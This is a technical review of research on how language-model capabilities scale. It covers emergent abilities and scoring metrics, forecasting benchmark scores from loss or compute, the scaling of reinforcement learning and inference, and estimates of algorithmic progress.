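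Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92 percent of the sudden abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-bench appeared under just two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model assigned the right option the highest probability. The strength of this evidence depends on how many BIG-bench scores use those two rules. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a more direct test on tasks where the multiple-choice scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped. The jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to the options.

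Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Wei and colleagues had already accepted part of this argument. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the answers improved while the scores were still close to chance. But they objected that the improving loss didn't explain why the scores later rose, or show at what model size they would. The jump in scores also matters to people who use the model, because the answer to a sum is wrong even if only one digit is.

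### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found tasks where a finer score did not reveal early progress, so scoring is not the whole explanation. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens on 12 English and Chinese datasets. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch for different lengths of time. All the models had the same data, tokenizer and basic design.

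Models with the same loss scored nearly the same, regardless of their size or how long they had trained. This is some of the best evidence that task performance depends on loss rather than on size itself. On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams, and the English and Chinese versions of a collection of school mathematics problems.

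Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of exams using the probability the model gave to the right option, and the threshold was still there. The Brier score, where lower is better, started to improve before the threshold, but this was not a sign of knowledge. On a question with four options, a model that gives each a probability of 25 percent has a Brier score of 0.75, while one that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5. A model can therefore lower its score a lot just by becoming less sure of its guesses, and no model with a loss above the threshold did better than 0.75.

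It is unlikely that the models knew the answers but not how to pick a lettered option, because a reading test with a similar format improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty explains the contrast, since the reading test supplies the passage that contains the answer, while the exams require outside knowledge. They scored only the final answers to the mathematics problems, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain the jump there.

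The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to the data and tokenizer used in the study, so another laboratory could not look for the same value in its own models. It also could not have found the threshold from models with higher losses, because all 28 of the smaller models were still close to chance on these four datasets.

Part of the dispute is about the word "emergent". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists other meanings, including any ability a model was not explicitly trained to have. Changing the scoring rule does not affect whether such abilities exist.

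### Predicting a score in two steps

If scores depend on loss, a forecaster can go from compute to loss and then from loss to score, as Meta did for Llama 3. The second step usually uses an S-shaped logistic curve:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is the largest possible gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which a model has made half of that gain, and k sets the curve's steepness. On the steep part of the curve, a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the predicted score. For example, with a = 0.7 and k = 10, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss, about as much as the loss varies between random seeds, shifts the predicted score by up to 3.5 percentage points.

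Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain a further problem with multiple-choice questions in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The loss on the right answer depends only on the probability of that answer, but the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which change with scale too. Suppose a question has two options, and a larger model raises the probability of the right one from 0.02 to 0.04 and that of the wrong one from 0.01 to 0.05. The remaining probability is on other text. The loss on the right answer improves from 3.91 to 3.22, but the model now gets the question wrong. This can easily happen because a better model shifts probability from nonsense toward plausible answers, including well-chosen wrong options.

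The researchers measured the effect in five families of open models on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the result followed training compute, using a correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. On ARC Challenge, the benchmark in Meta's forecast, about 90 percent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the logarithm of the right answer's probability. When the researchers divided that probability by the total for all the options, the share fell to about 40 percent. Counting answers as right or wrong weakened the relation further. Using the Brier score did not restore the relation, because that score also depends on the wrong options. The researchers suggest forecasting the probabilities of the wrong options as well. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes some of this noise, so the score on a whole benchmark can be more predictable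 than the result on any one question.

### When equal losses are not equally useful

The relation between loss and task score changes with the training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) trained transformers and Mamba models, which have a different architecture, with about 420 million parameters. It found that the choice of training data substantially changed how loss on general text relates to loss on tasks. In their study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues therefore assume that equal loss means equal capability only among models trained on the same data.

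*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. One test was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a description. When loss was measured on C4, both groups of models followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag performance. When it was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better on HellaSwag for a given loss. On another task, which asks questions about a passage, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training collection looked better. A developer who relies on a single loss could therefore choose the wrong dataset.

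### Irregular tasks, and tasks that get worse

Lourie and colleagues also re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used to test their models. Scores improved along a smooth curve that a forecaster could extend on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

Some of this irregularity comes from how researchers run the tests. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in another group's. The two groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. The other group found no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie and colleagues left out another task because a version of the testing software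 listed the wrong answers as correct.

But larger models do worse on some tasks, at least over some range of sizes. Training rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people write many false things, so a model that imitates them better may repeat a popular misconception more reliably. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that its developers chose because GPT-3 models answered them badly, and no GPT-3 model did better than chance. Smaller versions of DeepMind's Gopher also scored at chance, but the 280-billion-parameter version scored more than 20 percentage points above chance. GPT-4 likewise reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which earlier models had done worse as they grew. A decline in scores as models grow is therefore poor evidence that even larger models will do worse.

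### Forecasting scores directly

Other researchers leave out the loss and predict scores from compute. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For runs with 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the score, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. The formula closely resembles OpenAI's for GPT-4's programming scores. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

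The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over 12 benchmarks and was largest, at 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula missed by an average of 1.5 points (2.0 percent of the score), while two versions of the two-step method missed by 4.4 points (6.7 percent) and 4.7 points (6.4 percent). The direct formula's average error on the six multiple-choice benchmarks alone was also 1.5 points. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-step method's larger errors to mistakes in the first step, which the second step amplifies.

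However, they fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it can extend a rise that has begun but can't predict when one will begin, which is the hardest part of the problem. They acknowledge that forecasts become reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. The training data also matter, since models trained on web text alone stayed at chance on mathematics and code.

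In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) predict scores with a small neural network instead of a chosen formula. They trained it on the records of 144 training runs, covering models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 datasets. The network takes the scores from the first 20 percent of a new run, along with the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 tokens of text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, even though the researchers gave the logistic curves the true future loss.

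About 90 percent of the improvement came from using the run's early scores and a more flexible predictor, and the rest from using individual token probabilities instead of an average. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6 percent of the time, compared with 63.7 percent for the logistic curves.

The average error of 1.99 points is less impressive than it looks, because the 66 tasks seem to be nine benchmarks plus the 57 subjects of MMLU, and small models improve little on MMLU. Predicting the same average score for every model would have given an error of only 3.9 points on MMLU, compared with 2.0 for the network. The method also works only on a run that has already started, so it can help a laboratory decide whether to stop a run but not whether to begin one.

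### Forecasts from mixed collections of models

Published models differ in their data, design and later training, so a single curve predicts their performance less accurately. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, fitted a formula based on compute and prompt length to variants of two Llama 2 models. For a larger Llama 2 model with about five times the compute, the formula was off by 0.2 to 3.1 points on three kinds of task. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, it underestimated the common-sense reasoning score by 26 points. The formula doesn't account for some developers getting better performance from the same compute.

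Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* by focusing on the best models. They collected scores for about 7,000 models, most of them post-trained. For each level of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only 2 percent of models exceed. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this score was 83 percent on a test of following instructions and 54 percent on hard mathematics problems.

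They then checked whether a curve fitted to one period still held for models released in the next. It did on four of six benchmarks, where the share of models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. On mathematics, the limit kept rising. The test is lenient, because a curve too high for any model to reach would also be off by only 2 points. Across all six benchmarks, the fitted curve was off by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a baseline that ignored compute.

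Base models trained with more compute sometimes scored lower than those trained with less. The best scores after post-training rose with compute much more consistently. Compute may therefore be a better predictor of how well a model can perform after post-training than of how well it performs before.

### Why the results differ

The five studies seem to disagree about whether scores are predictable, but they asked different questions.

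| Study | Models | What was predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | One group's models, trained on several datasets | Shape of the curve from loss to score, 46 tasks | 39% of tasks predictable |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 130 runs with one recipe | Scores at up to 6.7 times the compute, 12 tasks | Average error of 2.0 points |
| Hu and colleagues | Open models from several families | Last 80% of a run from the first 20%, 66 tasks | Average error of 1.99 points |
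| Montgomery and colleagues | Two Llama 2 sizes, tested on five other models | Scores from compute and prompt length, 3 kinds of task | Errors of 0.2 to 26 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 7,000 models from many developers | Best scores in the next period, 6 tasks | Stable on four tasks |

They also judged success differently. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as unpredictable if its scores had no clean trend, but such a task can still have a small forecasting error. If every model scores between 24 and 27 percent, a forecast of 25 percent will be off by at most two percentage points. The average error can therefore be low even when few tasks have a clean trend.

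The results also depend on the choice of models and tasks. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe, popular benchmarks and runs that already scored above chance, all of which make a smooth curve more likely. The study of 46 tasks used models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, many of them far smaller, and some of the flat curves might have risen with more compute. The 39 percent figure describes those tasks at those model sizes and may not hold for today's largest models.

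Finally, none of these studies forecast very far ahead. The runs in Hu and colleagues' test grew fivefold after the forecast, Zhang and colleagues did not extrapolate in compute, and the largest model Montgomery and colleagues tested used about 13 times as much compute as the largest in their fit. By comparison, OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores covered a 1,000-fold increase in compute.

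## How much do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add?

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raised OpenAI's scores more than twice as much between GPT-4o and o3 as better pretraining did between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Almost none of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 shows up in pretraining loss. Forecasters who predict loss from compute, and then scores from loss, therefore need a second set of curves for what happens after pretraining. Researchers have far less data on those curves, and they disagree about how much compute further gains will take.

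### How a model learns from checkable tasks

In the most productive form of reinforcement learning (RL), a program can check whether the model's answer is right. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical procedure. The model makes 16 separate attempts at a mathematics problem, each with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens for the solution. A program compares only the final answer with the known one and gives the attempt a reward of 1 if they match and −1 if they don't.

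Each attempt's reward is compared with the average for all 16. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average reward is −0.5, so the right attempts are 1.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

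Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute for the feedback it provides. In pretraining, the model gets a correction on every token, but in reinforcement learning it gets a single score for thousands of tokens. Most of the hardware is used to generate attempts. In a standard run, 64 of the 80 chips generated solutions and only 16 updated the model. The method also needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, so laboratories apply it after pretraining.

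### Two new quantities to scale

A laboratory can spend more compute on RL training, which it pays for once, or on inference, which it pays for every time someone uses the model. OpenAI showed the effect of both in 2024, when it announced its first reasoning model, o1. It plotted the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, against the logarithm of each kind of compute, and each set of points lay close to a straight line.

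In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much accuracy rises with compute. Using 100 times as much RL compute raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent, and using 100 times as much inference compute raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. Neither trend can continue at the same rate, since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, and Ord presumes that each is the middle of an S-shaped curve.

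The effects of reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning are hard to separate, because RL trains a model to use long reasoning well. In one comparison of a base model with a reasoning model, Ord found that RL helped somewhat even when the reasoning stayed the same length. It helped much more by letting the model make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long.

### Gains that the loss does not register

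A model's pretraining loss is fixed before RL begins, so it doesn't reflect any gains from RL. Kaplan's December 2026 post illustrates this by comparing several models' losses with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
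|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The OpenAI losses cannot be compared with the Claude losses. From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did not train to reason at length, had a clearly lower loss than any of these models but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a cap on loss as a way to pace development. Such a cap would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, even though o3 is more capable.

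The Claude models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Most of their gain, 7.6 of 10.5 points, came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. These comparisons cannot show how much RL, longer reasoning and other post-training, such as training on better examples, each contributed.

Hand-picked models could exaggerate the effect. Ivanov's estimate, a gain of 6.9 ECI points a year at equal loss, covers 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. It comes from fitting

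ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

where the loss is that of the base model and c is the yearly gain at a fixed loss. The best open-weight scores were rising by 13.3 points a year, so gains at a fixed loss were 52 percent as fast as the overall trend, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. Measuring loss on code or on web text made little difference.

The 52 percent is an upper estimate of what RL and longer reasoning contributed, because c includes every improvement that leaves the loss unchanged. Some developers also train their models to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, which would let them benefit from RL that another company paid for. Ivanov thinks the figure might not hold for closed models, or if a cap on loss pushed all effort into post-training.

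### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Can small RL runs predict large ones, as small pretraining runs do? Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters. They held back 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems, and every 100 training steps they measured the pass rate, the share of attempts at those problems that were right. They fitted it with

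R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the pass rate after RL compute C, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In an invented example with R₀ = 25 percent, A = 65 percent, C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours and B = 2, the pass rate rises as follows:

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling |
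|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 33.0% | |
| 5,000 | 45.0% | 12.0 points |
| 10,000 | 57.0% | 12.0 points |
| 20,000 | 62.6% | 5.6 points |
| 40,000 | 64.4% | 1.7 points |

When C is much larger than C_mid, the formula reduces to

A − R ≈ (A − R₀) × (C_mid/C)^B

This is a power law, as in pretraining, but a far steeper one. Khatri and colleagues measured a B of about 2 for their best recipe, so each doubling of compute removes about three quarters of the remaining gap to the ceiling. In pretraining, by the corrected Chinchilla formula, each doubling removes about 12 percent of the avoidable loss. Pretraining can therefore keep improving a model slowly over many orders of magnitude of compute, while an RL run on one model and one set of problems can achieve most of its gain in a few doublings. This doesn't show that RL is the better use of compute, because pass rates and losses are different measures.

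The main test was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to the first 50,000 predicted that the pass rate would level off at 0.645, and it levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same points predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the researchers left out more of the early run, the power law's ceiling fell to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve's stayed at 0.645. A curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger mixture-of-experts model's run accurately predicted its results up to 45,000.

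These forecasts extrapolate much less far than pretraining forecasts. The main one covered a doubling of compute, while the Llama 3 forecast covered a 3,800-fold increase. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on AIME rose too, but the study did not forecast performance on unfamiliar kinds of task.

### What moves the ceiling

Some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling, and others mainly affected how quickly the model approached it. Using more precise arithmetic in the last layer had one of the largest effects, raising the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision matters because the chips that generate solutions and the chips that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch. Replacing the formula that turns rewards into updates also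 raised the ceiling by a large margin.

A bigger model, larger batches and longer reasoning also raised the limit on performance. The mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Allowing 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a better final result. A laboratory that compared the two settings only on short runs would have chosen the worse one, as can happen with pretraining methods whose gains fade with scale.

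By contrast, how the researchers averaged the errors or rescaled the rewards mostly affected speed. The same was true of a system in which the chips that generate solutions ran continuously and switched to each updated model as soon as it was ready.

The division is not clear-cut. After Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices, they reversed each one in turn, and most versions reached nearly the same ceiling. With the other choices in place, even the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped the larger one. Several of the choices evidently correct the same instabilities, so a developer cannot add up their separate effects. Three repeats of the same run gave ceilings that differed by up to about 0.015, and the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

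### Better base models gain more from RL

Khatri and colleagues kept the base model fixed in most experiments, so their work doesn't settle how to divide compute between pretraining and RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this question using chess, because small models can play it well enough to be informative and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to a billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied RL on puzzles. The model earned a reward only if it got every move of the solution right.

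Pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL, at a rate that rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Similarly, the longer a billion-parameter language model was pretrained on mathematical text, the faster it improved during RL and the higher it scored afterward. Pretraining loss therefore doesn't measure the gain from RL, but it helps predict how large that gain can be.

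The optimal split of compute between pretraining and RL shifted toward RL as the budget grew. For the 20-million-parameter chess model, RL's optimal share rose from 5 to 32 percent. With a small budget, starting RL earlier did not make up for starting from a weaker pretrained model, but at larger budgets further pretraining brought diminishing returns.

Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line against the logarithm of RL compute rather than a full S-shaped curve, because most of their runs ended before performance levelled off and would have given an unreliable estimate of the ceiling. Any laboratory that tries to save compute by forecasting a ceiling from short runs faces the same limitation.

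Straight lines of this kind also appear outside language models. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), the average reward changed too irregularly to extrapolate, but an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players, rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. Forecasts based on the Elo rating worked for up to a hundredfold increase in compute, compared with a doubling in the language-model test. As with the sudden jumps in benchmark scores, whether a trend was predictable depended largely on the measure used.

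### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

If RL only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, its gains should run out once the model does so reliably. Researchers test this by giving the base model many tries. If the chance of solving a problem in one attempt is p, the chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a base model solves one problem 20 percent of the time and another 1 percent. Its average success rate on a single try is 10.5 percent, but with 1,024 tries at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. If reinforcement learning raises the first probability to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero, the single-try average increases to 45 percent, but the model can solve only one of the two problems, however many tries it gets.

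In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models with RL on 48,000 mathematics problems and often found this pattern, especially in mathematics. But on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised one model's success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent on a single try and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024 tries.

They also compared the strategies in the model's solutions before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 percent of the solutions after RL used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at that question. These strategies may not reflect new abilities, because a rare strategy could easily be missing from 16 samples. In chess, Shen and colleagues likewise found that RL mostly strengthened moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles,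 it made correct moves that had been nearly absent more likely, but also reinforced some wrong moves.

The uneven spread of the gains may matter more for forecasting. Training on mathematics improved mathematics in both models, but on many other tasks, training on the same problems improved one model and made the other worse. Cheng and colleagues explain that RL makes a model more likely to use strategies that work on its training problems, which hurts its performance on tasks that need different ones. The reliability of their fitted scaling curves also depended on the training mixture and the kind of test. A smooth curve on one set of problems is therefore a poor guide to general capability, and a laboratory that wants broad gains needs many kinds of RL tasks.

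### The dispute over cost

Ord argues that the gains RL can deliver with little additional compute are nearly exhausted. Based on the slopes in OpenAI's chart, RL needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference for the same improvement, so a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute helps about as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute. A later OpenAI chart is roughly consistent with this, with accuracy on a version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. The 10,000-fold figure is rounded, and the readings from the two charts, taken literally, imply that going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 4,300 and 7,400 times as much RL compute, respectively.

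Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first because RL started so small. In Ord's illustration, if o1's RL used 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, using ten times as much for o3 would have brought the total to only 1.1 times pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point in July 2025. Ord estimates that a gain comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. That would leave longer reasoning as the main route to further gains, and longer reasoning requires extra compute every time the model is used.

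Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that more inference often improves performance more than additional RL does, but questions both parts of the conclusion. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 chart, and the slopes are estimated from only a few points. Better methods can also make the slopes steeper. Performance rose more than twice as steeply with Khatri and colleagues' RL recipe as with an older one, though they used far less compute than o1 or o3.

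The cost of a given level of performance also falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to answer about 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. This estimate may overstate the savings on real work, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

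Ord also assumed in his estimate that pretraining had stalled, but base models improved markedly in 2026. If the chess results carry over, a better base model makes each unit of RL compute more productive, so the slope measured on o1 would change as base models improve. The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found do support part of Ord's argument, since more RL on the same model and problems eventually adds almost nothing.

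Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* examines the inference cost of achieving the time horizons METR measured, and finds moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the best systems was rising exponentially. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* objects that total costs can rise either because a model costs more to run on the same task or because it completes larger tasks. If a person charges $60 an hour and a model costs 3 percent as much, the model costs $1.80 for a task that takes the person one hour and $18 for one that takes ten. The cost is ten times higher, but it is still 3 percent of what the person would charge.

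Redwood Research checked this against METR's data in a more detailed analysis. On tasks near the length that each model completes half the time, successful attempts by the best models cost about 3 percent as much as human labour, and this percentage did not rise from one generation of models to the next. Limiting spending per task to 1/32 of the human cost hardly slowed progress, and time horizons still doubled about every three months.

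The analysis attributes Ord's higher figures to how Ord calculated them. Ord divided the budget a model needs to reach its full time horizon by the length of that horizon, but that budget also has to cover some tasks much longer than the horizon. For GPT-5, this method implied a budget of more than $10 for horizons of one to two hours, whereas the median successful attempt at a task of that length cost $1.29.

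Redwood's percentages are probably too low for ordinary work, because models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of any given length and benchmark tasks have clearer goals than most jobs. The lack of an upward trend is more reliable than the percentages themselves, because it persisted when the analysis included failed attempts, although failed attempts by a few reasoning models were expensive. This is evidence against the worry that AI labour is becoming unaffordable, but it does not show that RL compute scales well, because the data cannot separate the effect of RL from that of better base models.

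## How much of the progress comes from compute, and how much from better methods?

Larger training runs and better methods have both contributed a great deal. Published estimates of the gain from methods range from about twofold to sixfold a year, with wide margins of error. The compute used in notable training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Nobody can divide the credit exactly, because some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones, and that extra gain depends on both the method and the compute.

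### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the two kinds of progress by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from better methods since a reference date. Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP one year and another with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP the next, and its methods become three times as efficient in between. Matching the second model with the first year's methods would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so effective compute has grown twelvefold. Because the factors multiply, researchers usually calculate each factor's share of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Here compute accounts for log 4 / log 12, or 56 percent, and methods account for 44 percent.

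A laboratory can look up how much compute it used, but the gain from better methods is harder to measure. It depends on how much compute the older methods would have needed for the same result, and laboratories have little reason to train an outdated model at that size. Researchers have estimated the gain by fitting curves to data from historical models, retraining old designs, and linking results across benchmarks.

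### Fitting a curve to historical models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 whose developers or other researchers had tested them on standard collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula, left out the irreducible loss because their data could not pin it down, and let each parameter and each token become more valuable over time:

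L = A/(N × e^(at))^α + B/(D × e^(bt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates of improvement. Effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If the effective number of parameters doubled every 24 months and the effective amount of data every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

The doubling time estimated from the real data was 8.4 months, or a gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a 95 percent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolating from 2014 to 2023, Ho and colleagues estimated a total gain of about 22,000 times from methods, compared with about a million times from physical compute. But small differences in the doubling time compound, so over nine years the ends of their range imply gains of about 190 times and 17 million times. They also found no gain as large as 10,000 times anywhere in their data.

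The effects of compute and better methods are hard to separate statistically, mainly because newer models were usually both larger and better designed. Ho and colleagues also calculated how much each factor lowered the prediction error, averaging over the orders in which the factors could be added. By that measure, compute accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement.

### Retraining old designs

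Training models with and without a method is a more direct test of its value. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a given loss. Most of the newer components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from LSTMs to transformers, they cut it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Adding rough estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to a factor of about 76, far below the estimated 22,000.

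Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied model size. They trained LSTMs and transformers with up to 29 million parameters and fitted power laws to the loss above a floor of 1.9. The exponent on compute was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 14 percent of the loss above the floor for an LSTM and 19 percent for a transformer, so the transformer's advantage grows with compute. A transformer with components from around 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so later changes mostly lowered the curve without making it steeper.

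Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they took as the typical scale of a notable model in 2023, gave the following gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers, sized by the 2020 rule | 352 times | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

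At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same methods might reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, which is less than the gain from a decade of improving chips. A university group training tiny models would have seen far less progress than a large laboratory did.

The extrapolation covers a factor of tens of thousands in compute. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would range from 485 to 35,860 times. That range includes 22,000, so the experiments don't refute the earlier estimate, but they do suggest that the gain came from different sources. The models also read passages of only 128 tokens, which probably makes LSTMs look better than they would on longer passages, since Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs fall behind on later tokens. But researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers, and similar effort might have improved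 the LSTMs.

### Linking benchmarks

Both of these studies measure prediction error and stop at 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) covered newer models and a wider range of abilities by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability rating and each benchmark a difficulty rating, and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve as capability rises relative to difficulty. This lets them compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

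The next step was to relate capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute with fixed methods, and b rises as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated an average k of 0.168 from three generations of Meta's Llama models, which they used because models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

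This figure depends heavily on k, because if compute helps less, better methods must explain more of the progress. The first two Llama generations gave gains of about 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 gave 20 times, and the full range was 1 to 50 times. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

| Study | Performance measure | Yearly gain from methods | Range |
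|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction error of 231 historical models | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Prediction error of retrained small models, extrapolated | 2.1 times | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | about 6 times | 1 to 50 |

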